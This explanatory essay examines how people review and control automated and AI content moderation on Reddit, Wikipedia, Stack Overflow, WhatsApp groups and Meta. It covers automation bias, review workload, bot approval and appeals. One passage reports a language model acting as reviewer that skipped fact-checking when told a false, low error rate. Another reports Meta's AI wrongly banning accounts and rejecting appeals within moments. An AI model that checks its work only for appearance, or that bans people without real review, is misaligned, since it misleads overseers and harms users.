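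Reviewers sometimes overlook relevant information that is already in front of them. In an experiment reported in *ComplLLM* (2026), 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. They could read each conversation and see how one group of earlier annotators had labelled it. With only this information, their accuracy was 49.8%. It was 48.2% when they also saw a direct prediction from another AI model, and 60.9% when they also saw short descriptions of cues that the earlier annotators tended to miss. The cues came from conversations that the participants could already read, so the descriptions helped by showing them where to look. Accuracy here meant agreement with the majority of all annotators, which may not be the standard a particular community wants.

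Finally, rejecting a machine's decision can take more effort than accepting it. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though it may have been too small to matter. A forum creates the same imbalance if confirming a ban takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation. Moderators who reject a ban may also risk annoying the colleague who wrote the bot, or being blamed if the member offends again.

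### How much work does review take?

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts a day, of which 100 break the rules. Its classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts. It therefore flags 90 violations and 495 acceptable posts, which means only about 15% of its flags are right. The classifier judges about 95% of all posts correctly, but acceptable posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

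At 30 seconds each, the 585 flagged posts take almost five hours to review. Reviewers may need longer than that, since participants in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues typically spent more than three minutes on an illegal post, although they also had to explain their choice. At 204 seconds per post, the review would take 33 hours.

The forum can reduce the work by raising the classifier's threshold, but the classifier will then miss more violations. The middle row of the table below uses the figures above. The other two rows assume plausible error rates for a higher and a lower threshold.

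| Threshold | Violations flagged | Acceptable posts flagged | Total to review | Share of flags that are right | Time at 30 seconds each | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 99 (1%) | 169 | 41% | 1 h 25 min | 30 |
| Middle | 90 | 495 (5%) | 585 | 15% | 4 h 53 min | 10 |
| Low | 98 | 1,980 (20%) | 2,078 | 5% | 17 h 19 min | 2 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 20 more violations and adds about ten minutes of review for each. Lowering it from middle to low catches only eight more and adds over an hour and a half for each. Reading all the posts that the classifier did not flag would be impractical. At the middle threshold, those 9,415 posts would take 78 hours to read and contain ten violations.

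These figures assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If a moderator judges 80% of flagged posts correctly, whether or not they break the rules, she removes 72 of the 90 violations and 99 of the 495 acceptable posts, so more than half of her removals are wrong. Automatic removal would have taken down all 495 acceptable posts, so her review still helps a great deal, but she also leaves up 18 violations that the classifier had caught.

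Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A forum for abuse survivors might accept more wrongful removals than a forum for political debate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes training a second model to predict when a language model's moderation verdicts are unreliable, and passing cases to people when the harm avoided by reducing errors outweighs the added review work. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give a wrongful removal, which is a judgment about the community's values.

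Raising the threshold does not always solve the problem of false alarms. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Wikipedia comments and applied it to Reddit comments. Even with a threshold of 0.93, only 58% of the comments it flagged were hateful. When they tried a version of the model on a live subreddit, the moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false alarms.

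### What makes review better?

One remedy for automation bias is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, but Mishra and colleagues note that such methods demand more effort. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, but they still gave up 38 correct judgments. To prevent a moderator from changing her verdict to match the bot's, a forum could keep her first verdict and send the case to a second moderator whenever it differs from the bot's.

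A forum can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by planting test cases, as airport security does when it inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. Suppose a forum adds 50 wrongful flags to a moderator's queue over a month and she rejects 35 of them. Her detection rate is about 70%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. If she also rejected 14 of the bot's own wrongful flags, the bot probably made about 20 in total. The forum needs this independent estimate of the bot's errors to judge her record. Planting errors also makes them more frequent, which may help keep her alert.

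However, *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted defects can overstate how often reviewers catch mistakes, presumably because invented mistakes are easier to spot than natural ones. Real past mistakes would make better tests. Moderators should know that the queue contains tests, and the software must never carry out the planted bans.

Moderators should also know how often the bot is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* tested how a stated error rate affects checking, with a language model as the reviewer. When the prompt gave the drafts' error rate as 3%, though it was really 30%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When the prompt gave the true rate, the model looked something up in every review. People may not react as strongly, but the result suggests that a forum should tell its moderators the error rate it has measured, even if that rate is high.

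Studies disagree on whether it helps when an AI explains its output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to collect 420 papers on generative AI, found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output. This is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the gain. The results may differ partly because some explanations were easier to check than others. Research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

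The content of an explanation also affects how well reviewers catch mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check facts in the output of Google's Gemini models with help from an AI fact-checker. On cases where the fact-checker was unsure, showing its verdict together with its reasoning or confidence made people less accurate when the verdict was wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% where the fact-checker was right, and did not lower it where the fact-checker was wrong. A moderation screen based on this finding would show the rule, the thread and any earlier warnings, but leave out the bot's argument for a ban.

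### Letting people choose what the model may decide

Lai and colleagues tried to replace case-by-case review with what they call conditional delegation, in which people decide in advance which kinds of case a model may handle by itself. In their experiment, a participant searched for comments containing a keyword, looked at how the model had classified them, and decided whether to trust it on comments with that keyword. The model could then flag only comments that it classified as toxic and that contained one of the chosen keywords.

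The word "you" would be useless as a keyword filter in AutoModerator because it appears in so many harmless comments. But it worked well as a delegation rule on Wikipedia comments, because the model could usually tell a personal attack from an ordinary use of the word.

In the experiment, half of the 240 crowdworkers worked with Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and half with Reddit comments, which did not. On both, the flags from participants' rules were right more often than those of the model alone. They also beat a comparison group's plain keyword rules on Wikipedia comments, but not on Reddit comments, because the model was too weak there for people's choices to make up the difference. Explanations did not improve the rules. A list of the words that most influenced the model made them slightly worse on Reddit, perhaps by steering people towards common swear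 words that often appear in harmless comments.

Conditional delegation is a form of anticipatory oversight. It suits volunteers because it replaces hundreds of hurried decisions with a few they can take their time over. However, the model does nothing about violations outside the categories people have delegated to it, so people must find those themselves or accept that they will stay up. The method is best for minor, frequent decisions such as hiding comments. A forum might reasonably choose not to delegate permanent bans at all.

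### What if the model is more accurate than its reviewers?

A reviewer who catches most of an automated system's errors can still make the results worse by reversing correct decisions. Suppose a bot decides 1,000 cases and gets 95% of them right. A moderator corrects 30 of its 50 errors but wrongly reverses 38 of its 950 correct decisions, or 4%, which leaves 58 errors instead of 50. In general, if the bot's error rate is *e* and the moderator catches a share *c* of its errors, review improves accuracy only if she wrongly reverses less than *ce*/(1 − *e*) of its correct decisions. The limit is about 3.2% in this example, and would be about 0.6% if the bot were 99% accurate and she caught the same share of its errors.

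In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them produced a gain when people were more accurate than the AI and a loss when the AI was more accurate. Their 2026 analysis found a similar overall loss of 0.35 standard deviations, but only 171 of its 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the evidence on this point is thinner than the total suggests. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier trial in which GPT-4 performed well alone, but access to it did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

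Two tasks from a single research project in the 2024 meta-analysis, both presented on the same kind of screen, show the pattern. People were worse than the AI at detecting fake hotel reviews, and giving them the final say made decisions less accurate than the AI's alone. But people were better than the AI at identifying birds, and the two together were more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

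An alternative is to send people only the cases they are likely to judge better than the automated system. Jain and colleagues tested this with 1,918 statements. Their AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 statements where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Letting people decide just those statements raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also giving them the AI's evidence raised it to 91.3%.

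Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had much less success with a wider range of problems, including reading long texts and detecting deception. They used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between them could have gained at most about nine percentage points. The actual gain was 0.4 points, because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

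| Task | People alone | AI alone | Combined | How they combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | People had the final say on every case |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | People had the final say on every case |
| Checking facts | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | People decided cases where the AI was unsure |
| Mixed questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | Software chose between them by their confidence |

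The right arrangement can also change as people improve. When Jain and colleagues repeated their study with more practised participants, the AI's evidence no longer helped them, and seeing its full reasoning with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. As models improve, people will probably outperform them in fewer cases. A forum that introduces review based on one good trial should therefore repeat the trial periodically.

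All these comparisons depend on each case having a right answer. There is a right answer about a bird's species, but whether a sarcastic remark is harassment depends on what the community means by harassment. Members may also think a wrongful ban is far worse than a missed violation. In that case, the forum could let reviewers cancel bans but not add them, even if this lowers overall accuracy.

### What else is review for?

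*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a proposal to judge moderation by its legitimacy as well as its accuracy. Software would decide easy cases quickly. In hard cases, which involve values, cultural context or unclear intent, it would supply reasons to help a human expert decide. If accuracy were the only standard, some of these hard cases might be better left to the model, but members may still want a person to decide them.

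Some evidence suggests that they do. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) summarizes research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgment even when an algorithm is at least as good. The tendency is often stronger when the stakes are high or the question is subjective or ethical, and all three can be true of a ban for harassment. Some people dislike having a machine judge them, and others believe that human experts know things algorithms cannot capture.

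In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. Users considered expert panels more legitimate than either algorithms or juries of ordinary users. Whether users agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had made it. Adding a human reviewer may therefore do little to persuade members to accept a decision they think is wrong.

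Review also helps a community correct its rules. The potter whose links to free tutorials set off the self-promotion filter gets her post back if a moderator overrules the filter. If the moderator notices that most of the people whose posts she restores are teachers, she can change the filter to stop blocking them. Accuracy on individual cases does not measure this benefit. A reviewer can provide it without seeing every case, as long as she sees enough to recognize a pattern and has the authority to act on it.

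A person who has examined a case can also answer for the decision. She can tell a banned member which posts led to the ban and why his explanation did not change her mind. She can do this even if the model would have been slightly more accurate, but only if she made the decision herself.

Members may not be able to tell whether she did. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites experiments in which evaluators preferred texts labeled "human-written" to identical texts labeled "AI-generated", even when the labels were false. Similarly, the words "reviewed by a moderator" on a ban notice could make the ban more acceptable without making it more accurate, which is the danger Green saw in government policies. A forum that uses those words should also tell members what its moderators see, how long they usually spend on a case and how many of the planted errors they catch.

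## How do volunteer communities keep control of their bots and classifiers?

Volunteer communities keep control of their software mainly by writing its instructions, undoing its mistakes and switching it off when it causes problems. A contracted reviewer of a company's classifier can usually only undo its mistakes. But volunteers have little time, and being able to undo mistakes helps little if nobody looks for them. Reddit and Wikipedia have dealt with this problem for more than a decade, in rather different ways.

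### One AutoModerator rule

AutoModerator began as a volunteer's project, and Reddit adopted it for the whole site in 2015, as recounted in MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019). Moderators write its rules in YAML, a plain-text format in which each line sets a condition or an action. A bicycle-repair subreddit that attracts advertisers might use this rule:

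```
type: submission
title+body (includes): ["discount code", "free shipping"]
author:
    account_age: "< 7 days"
action: filter
action_reason: "Possible advertising from a new account"
```

The first line limits the rule to posts, so it ignores comments. The next lines look for either phrase in the title or text and check whether the account is less than a week old. If both are true, AutoModerator hides the post and gives the moderators the reason in the last line. The rule would catch a shop's advertisement, but also a beginner's question about whether the discount code she received is a scam.

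What happens to the beginner's question depends on the word after "action".

| Action | Can members see the post? | Does it wait in the moderators' queue? | Result if no moderator looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Yes | Yes | It stays up |
| Filter | No | Yes | It stays hidden |
| Remove | No | No | It stays hidden |

Filtering and removing a post look the same to a beginner, but a filtered post is sent to a moderator to reconsider, while a removed post appears only in records that moderators have to check on their own initiative. According to an early description of AutoModerator quoted in *Automation in Moderation* (Bloch-Wehba, 2021), human moderators would always be able to override it. They can override both filtering and removal, but only if they know that something needs overriding.

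The classic study of AutoModerator, *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, predates language models. For it, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. According to Lai and colleagues' summary, AutoModerator made moderation more efficient but also changed the work and could create unnecessary tasks. Somebody had to maintain the rules and deal with their mistakes. But moderators could find out who was responsible for a rule, because each subreddit recorded who changed its AutoModerator settings.

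*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) argues that AutoModerator leaves the burden on moderators, who often have to review its removals and answer complaints about them. Post Guidance, a newer Reddit feature, checks a post while its author is still writing it, so the author can reword it and avoid a removal. According to a summary in *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2025), the feature increased the number of posts that followed the rules and reduced moderators' workload.

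### What moderators do with the queue

*Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 moderators of 408 subreddits about the queue that collects reported and filtered posts. All but four used it, most commonly to check what the software had filtered. Several opened the filtered posts first so they could quickly release any that AutoModerator had caught by mistake. Others prioritized reports from members.

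More than 84% of respondents said they at least sometimes left the queue to look for context while reviewing a report. They read the rest of the thread, looked up the member's history or checked how the team had handled earlier cases. Some left Reddit to verify a claim. A moderator who does this forms her own view of the case. But one respondent, whose queue usually held fewer than 150 items, described clearing it in under ten minutes. At 150 items, that would be four seconds each, which is enough to spot obvious spam but hardly enough to read a thread.

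About three-quarters of respondents had experienced a "collision", in which two moderators worked on the same item at the same time. Most found collisions rare, but they annoyed moderators of busy subreddits because they wasted effort. When two moderators reached opposite decisions, though, some teams discussed the case and used it to train newcomers. A team that deliberately gave a few items to two people would learn how consistently it applied its rules.

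One of the four moderators who avoided the queue left most of the work in two subreddits, each with millions of members, to AutoModerator and custom AI systems so that people could concentrate on building the community. The queue is the only place on Reddit where moderators can systematically review filtered posts, so wrongly filtered posts in those subreddits probably stay hidden unless their authors complain.

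The survey relies on moderators' own accounts of what they do and did not measure how many of AutoModerator's mistakes they caught. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan also found their subreddits through people who had posted in forums about moderation, so the respondents may be more conscientious than most moderators.

Lambert and colleagues built the Positive Queue, a browser extension that helps moderators find posts worth encouraging. For each subreddit, they trained a model to predict which posts would receive high scores from members' votes. The extension used the predictions to label posts from "highly desirable" to "highly undesirable", and moderators could sort or filter by them. The researchers watched five moderators use it for an hour each on a copy of a subreddit they knew.

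Four of the five used the predictions to narrow down the posts, then relied mostly on the content, the author's history and their own judgment. Of the 13 posts they chose to encourage, the model had labelled four undesirable or highly undesirable. This was fortunate, because the model was not very accurate. It classified 77.5% of posts correctly in tests, but the test data contained twice as many low-scoring posts as high-scoring ones, so always predicting a low score would have been correct about two-thirds of the time.

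The moderators made the final decisions, but the ranking still influenced which posts they considered. One participant pointed out that votes favour posts that are quick to read. A moderator who looks only at the top of the ranking may never see a long, careful answer that few people have voted on. As a remedy, two participants suggested looking for posts where the prediction and the actual votes disagreed. Lambert and colleagues contacted 49 teams with more than 2,000 moderators but found only five participants, which is too few to show how moderators in general would behave. The participants' decisions also did not affect any real community.

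### How Wikipedia approves a bot

AutoModerator's rules take effect as soon as a moderator saves them. English Wikipedia is more cautious, and its bot policy requires approval before a bot starts work:

1. The operator, a volunteer who will run the bot, files a public request. It describes the task, how often the bot will edit and, usually, where to read its code. Other editors can ask questions or object.
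2. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, can authorize a short trial, often of about 50 edits.
3. Editors inspect the results, and the group approves or rejects the task. The operator has to apply again before giving the bot a substantially different one.
4. The bot edits from its own account, whose page names the operator. A public log records every edit, and other editors can undo them.
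5. If something goes wrong, any administrator can block the account. Many bots also have a stop button or a page that people can edit to halt them.

These steps meet the tracing condition better than most arrangements on company platforms. The operator understands the bot, has publicly accepted responsibility for it and must answer complaints. Operators usually go by pseudonyms, but other editors still know whom to ask.

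A bot can pass its trial and still make many mistakes later. One that makes no mistakes in 50 edits could still have a true error rate of up to about 6%, or 600 wrong edits in 10,000. Wikipedia therefore also depends on editors watching the bot after approval and on its operator responding when they find a problem.

ClueBot NG, which has removed vandalism since 2010, is a classifier trained on edits that people had labelled as vandalism or as constructive. It undoes new edits that score above a threshold. Its operators decide what share of constructive edits the bot may wrongly undo, and the software finds the threshold that meets this limit using labelled edits that were not part of its training.

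According to the bot's user page, its operators once allowed a false positive rate of 0.25%, and the bot caught about 55% of vandalism. They later lowered the limit to 0.1%, where it catches about 40%. If editors make 100,000 constructive edits and vandals make 5,000, the stricter limit saves 150 constructive edits but lets through another 750 acts of vandalism, or five for each constructive edit saved. This can be a sensible trade because people can still remove the vandalism later, whereas a newcomer whose first contribution is reverted may not return.

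Even at 0.1%, the bot would make 100 wrongful reversals in this example alongside 2,000 correct ones, so nearly 5% of its reversals would be mistakes. Editors can report these mistakes through a public form. The bot also normally doesn't undo the same person's edits to the same page twice in a day, so someone whose edit it wrongly removed can overrule it by restoring the edit, without waiting for an administrator.

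### What happened when the bot stopped

ClueBot NG went offline four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages to study how Wikipedia coped without it. Damaging edits stayed up almost twice as long. People and other tools eventually undid the edits that the bot would probably have caught, but they took much longer.

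The outages show that switching off the bot was a realistic option. A community gains little control from a stop button if it cannot manage without the bot. Wikipedia could manage because many editors still patrolled recent changes themselves, with software that helped them work quickly. A similar outage might be much harder for a subreddit whose moderators have stopped reading new posts. The evidence is from 2011, however, and does not show how well today's editors would cope.

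Wikipedia also uses classifiers that only flag edits and leave the decision to people. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) examines how these flags affect what patrollers do. Patrollers often treat certain facts about a contributor, such as the lack of an account, as warning signs. This can make them too suspicious of newcomers and too trusting of established editors. The researchers compared edits that scored just above the flagging threshold with edits that scored just below it, because the two groups should be almost identical except for the flag.

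Patrollers undid flagged edits more often, and the effect was especially strong for edits by established editors, whose mistakes might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Other editors were also less likely to restore an undone edit if it had been flagged. If automation bias had led patrollers to undo many good edits, one would expect more restorations. But an edit is restored only if somebody notices and cares, so a low number of restorations does not prove that the patrollers were right. TeBlunthuis and colleagues conclude that flagging can make moderation fairer in some circumstances but not all.

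### From keywords to intentions

In August 2026 Reddit announced that it would eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement functions. Rules Hub would take over much of this work, using language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule, an approach known as policy-as-prompt. A rule against advertising could then be used to remove a shop's promotion that avoids the words "discount code" while leaving up a beginner's question about a scam.

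Reddit's moderators still write the rules and choose whether a suspected violation is sent to the queue, filtered or removed automatically, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). They can test a rule on old posts before switching it on and read explanations of the system's actions in its logs. Testing on old posts improves on Wikipedia's short trials because moderators can see hundreds of results without affecting anyone.

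The change is still incomplete. Reddit tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities and acknowledged that it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The design firm ZURB reports that moderators complained that Rules Hub could enforce only two of eight rules. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit has promised to leave existing enforcement alone until it has tested the replacements with moderators.

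Even so, a change to Reddit's model can alter what a community enforces without anyone editing the rule, whereas an AutoModerator rule changes only when a moderator edits it. The September update improved the model so that it could handle more kinds of rule, so some rules that had been off might now come on, according to the company's announcement in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). Reddit said it would contact the affected communities first. Moderators who use Rules Hub would be wise to keep a set of old posts with known correct answers and retest them after every update.

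### Writing the rules with AI

Rules Hub applies rules that people have written. In *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when AI helps write the rules. They asked 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India to draft rules with Meta AI, the chatbot built into the app. The groups ranged from families to a housing society with 400 members. The administrators then looked at mock-ups of further features, such as an assistant that read the group's messages and warned offenders.

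Most administrators began with a one-line request and received 12 to 15 generic rules. They accepted some they had not thought of. A support group for people with albinism, which affects eyesight, exchanged many audio messages, and its administrator welcomed a suggestion to keep them short and clear. Another administrator liked a rule on responsible emoji use because members had been using them to make improper insinuations. Administrators who found it hard to phrase rules in English also valued the help.

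Administrators changed many of the other rules. The administrator of a neighbourhood group exempted local residents from a ban on business promotions. University administrators asked for stricter wording and explicit penalties, while friends wanted three or four friendly lines. The administrator of a family group rejected a rule that members should support each other "through thick and thin" because nobody in the family needed to be told. The administrator of a group of friends deleted a rule on permanent bans and expected his friends to mock him for posting written rules at all.

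The drafts also left out some of the groups' existing rules. One omitted the purchasing instructions of a group that bought beauty products together, and another omitted a ban on sexual content that the administrator had introduced after an incident. A polished list of 15 rules draws attention to what it includes, so an administrator could easily adopt it without noticing such an omission. Comparing the draft with the old rules line by line would be a simple precaution.

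When a member broke a rule, administrators of close-knit groups mostly wanted to speak to the person themselves, or at least to edit any automated message first. But a woman who ran a large group of mostly male computer science students wanted the AI to warn offenders she did not know, because they might harass her if she did it herself. Automation would give her more control, since she might not dare to enforce the rule without it.

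Many administrators felt they had no right to let the AI read a group's messages without the members' consent, and some wanted members to be able to withdraw that consent later. Several also wanted to discuss new rules with the group before adopting them. Nayak and colleagues interviewed only administrators, so the study doesn't show what ordinary members would have accepted. The enforcement features were only mock-ups, and people may behave differently once they have a convenient tool.

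### Who decides whether to use AI at all?

Introducing AI can itself be a key decision, because it affects every member and can change what the rules mean in practice. Two disputes show what volunteers can do when the organization that owns the site makes it.

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, announced a two-week trial of AI-generated summaries at the top of articles to make difficult topics accessible to more people. The summaries would appear on the mobile site, labeled as unverified, for a small share of readers who opted in. Many editors wanted no such text on Wikipedia. They argued that it could quickly damage a reputation for reliability that volunteers had spent years building, and objected that the Foundation had not properly consulted them.

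The Foundation paused the trial within about ten days, the technology news site 404 Media reported. The Foundation said it was still interested in making articles easier to read but would not introduce summaries without involving editors. This settled the immediate question in the editors' favour but left open who would have the final say if the two sides disagreed again, since involving editors could mean anything from surveying them to giving them a veto.

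The dispute at Stack Exchange was longer and more bitter. The company runs a network of question-and-answer sites, the largest of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. The moderators are volunteers, and on most established sites the users elect them. In December 2022 Stack Overflow's moderators banned answers written with ChatGPT, because many looked plausible but were wrong. At the end of May 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing posts and suspending people on suspicion of AI use, except in very limited circumstances.

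The company believed that moderators were suspending innocent contributors, partly because they trusted unreliable AI detectors. The moderators replied that they also used other evidence and that the policy would let many bad answers through. They also complained that their private instructions went further than the published version. On 5 June many of them went on strike. Volunteers also stopped running SmokeDetector, a bot they had built to find spam.

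The strike ended in August 2023 after negotiations. Moderators could again act against AI-generated posts using agreed kinds of evidence, but a detector's score alone was not enough. The company also agreed to consult moderators on policies that affected them. The settlement returned a decision that moderators considered theirs and gave contributors some protection against a faulty classifier.

The volunteers had no formal right to stop the plan in either case. Editors could threaten the Foundation with a lasting conflict, and moderators could withdraw labour that the company would have struggled to replace. Such power works best in large communities with experienced, well-organized volunteers. The administrator of a small Facebook group has no comparable power if Meta's software suspends the group.

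### Where volunteer control is weakest

Volunteers can lose control of a bot when its author leaves. Android Authority jokes that some AutoModerator rules were written by someone who has long since vanished from the subreddit. In October 2026, Reddit asked moderators to contact it if they did not know who maintained a bot their community relied on, which suggests it expected that some would not know. A month earlier, it had fixed a bug that made AutoModerator's version history show a deleted user instead of the person who had made a change.

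A bot may keep working for years after its author leaves, but it fails the tracing condition unless someone who understands it has taken it over. Published code helps only if someone else can read it. A community can protect itself better by requiring a second maintainer, a plain-language description and a few test posts with the expected results. The community could also switch the bot off for a day, while both maintainers are available, to find out what depends on it.

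The platform can also take a community's tools away. Many volunteer-written bots use Reddit's public data interface. Reddit stopped accepting new requests for access on 31 October 2026 and plans to end the remaining access in March 2027, to reduce scraping and automated abuse. Developers have to move their bots to Reddit's own platform, and the company has set up a $1 million programme to help them. This may well make bots safer and easier to trace. However, moderators will then depend on Reddit for both the software and the site, and they could not keep an independent bot running through a dispute.

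Smaller changes can have similar effects. In the survey by Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 28 of the 110 moderators used tools from outside Reddit, such as browser extensions that show a member's history. One complained that these no longer worked with the newer interface and that moderating was more cumbersome than two years earlier. Such a moderator still has the authority to review a case but is less able to do so.

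Control by moderators differs from control by members, because members do not normally elect a subreddit's moderators. The founder appoints the first ones, and moderators choose their colleagues. In its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, Reddit describes its approach to moderation as "akin to a democracy" because everyone can vote on posts and form communities. AutoModerator also exempts moderators' own posts from removal by default, so the people who write its rules may never experience its mistakes.

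A dispute in r/opensource, a subreddit about freely available software, shows the consequences. On 24 October 2026 its moderators banned AI projects. They also added requirements that shut out developers who work alone and people who do not speak English, according to *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026). A developer who had maintained a useful program for years without AI could therefore be unable to announce it there. After protests, the moderators promised to revisit the rules. Three days after the announcement, it was still unclear how the exceptions they had mentioned would work, according to *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026), a critical account from a site that promotes AI software.

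The moderators may have had good reasons, since too many carelessly generated projects could make such a forum useless. Members could complain, but they could not vote on the rules or replace the people who made them. A favourable first reaction also does not show that a rule has lasting support. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) found that members' opinions of how their community was run improved immediately after moderators added a rule, but the effect diminished after six months.

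Reddit does limit moderators' power in one respect. It has restricted how many large subreddits one person may moderate and announced that it would remove those who stayed over the limit, as reported in *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again*. This spreads power among more moderators, but the company chose the limit and enforces it. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, can take part in choosing the administrators who may block a bot. A subreddit's moderators could give members some say without Reddit's help by agreeing to put major changes to their filters to a vote and abide by the result, though members would have to trust them to keep that promise.

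## When a platform's software removes a post or a member, can a person review it?

Volunteers can switch off their own bots, but they can usually only appeal decisions made by the platform's software. Whether a person reads the appeal depends on the company, the penalty and where the member lives. In the European Union, platforms are not allowed to decide complaints by software alone. In many other places, members rely on what the company has promised.

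### Meta's move to AI enforcement

At the start of 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut back on automated moderation. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that using software to look for every kind of violation had caused too many mistakes, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. From then on, the software was to focus on serious violations such as terrorism and fraud.

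Meta (2026) announced in March 2026 that more advanced AI would take over much of its enforcement in the next few years, wherever the AI consistently did better than existing methods. The new systems use large language models. Meta would also rely less on outside firms, such as Accenture, that supply human reviewers, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

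By June, language models at Meta had taken over about half of the review requests that once went to people, and the company wanted to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. These figures come from a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta was also laying off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

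In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that some moderation teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarizes their complaints that the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts it should have left up. They also said mistakes had become harder to correct. According to one employee, even users who knew somebody at Meta struggled to reach anyone who could help. Staff who deal with failures all day can describe them well, but their accounts do not show how common the failures are.

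In March, Meta made two promises about human review of appeals against disabled accounts. Its announcement said that people would keep playing "a key role" in these appeals, which they could do just by designing the software that decides them. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) made the stronger promise that expert teams make the final decision. Neither promise covers appeals over removed posts.

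In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often appeal against a wrongful ban only through more AI. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions independently, received more than 750 eligible public comments for its first case about an account ban. The Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) reports that many commenters thought no person had been involved in their cases, even on appeal. Some had received a refusal within moments of appealing.

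A refusal that quick makes it doubtful that a person made the final decision. However, the commenters could not see who had decided, and some of their bans may date from before Meta made its promise. *Meta’s Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (Perez, 2026) gives examples of bans that look plainly mistaken. The operators of a rescued-pigeon account with more than 60,000 followers said that Meta had banned it for child sexual exploitation.

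### What the 13% figure measures

Meta answered its employees' complaints with test results. It told The Guardian that its new systems made, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against content that broke its rules, and found 10% more actual violations. It had given the Financial Times the same figures in June. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that, despite these figures, some employees thought the rollout was too fast. Meta's March announcements give results only for particular kinds of violation. In one test, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

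The 13% is a relative figure, and Meta's statement did not include the error rate for human reviewers. If reviewers make 10,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, the software would make 8,700. If they make 2,000, it would make 1,740. Software can also make more mistakes in total despite a lower error rate, because it can handle far more cases than people can. Making 15% more decisions would cancel the improvement.

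An average also hides differences between kinds of cases. The software could be much better than people at spotting English-language scams and worse at recognizing sarcasm in Amharic, so both Meta's figure and its employees' complaints may be correct. The figure may also count a wrongly removed joke the same as a wrongly closed account. It does not cover what happens after a mistake, which is what a banned member most needs to know.

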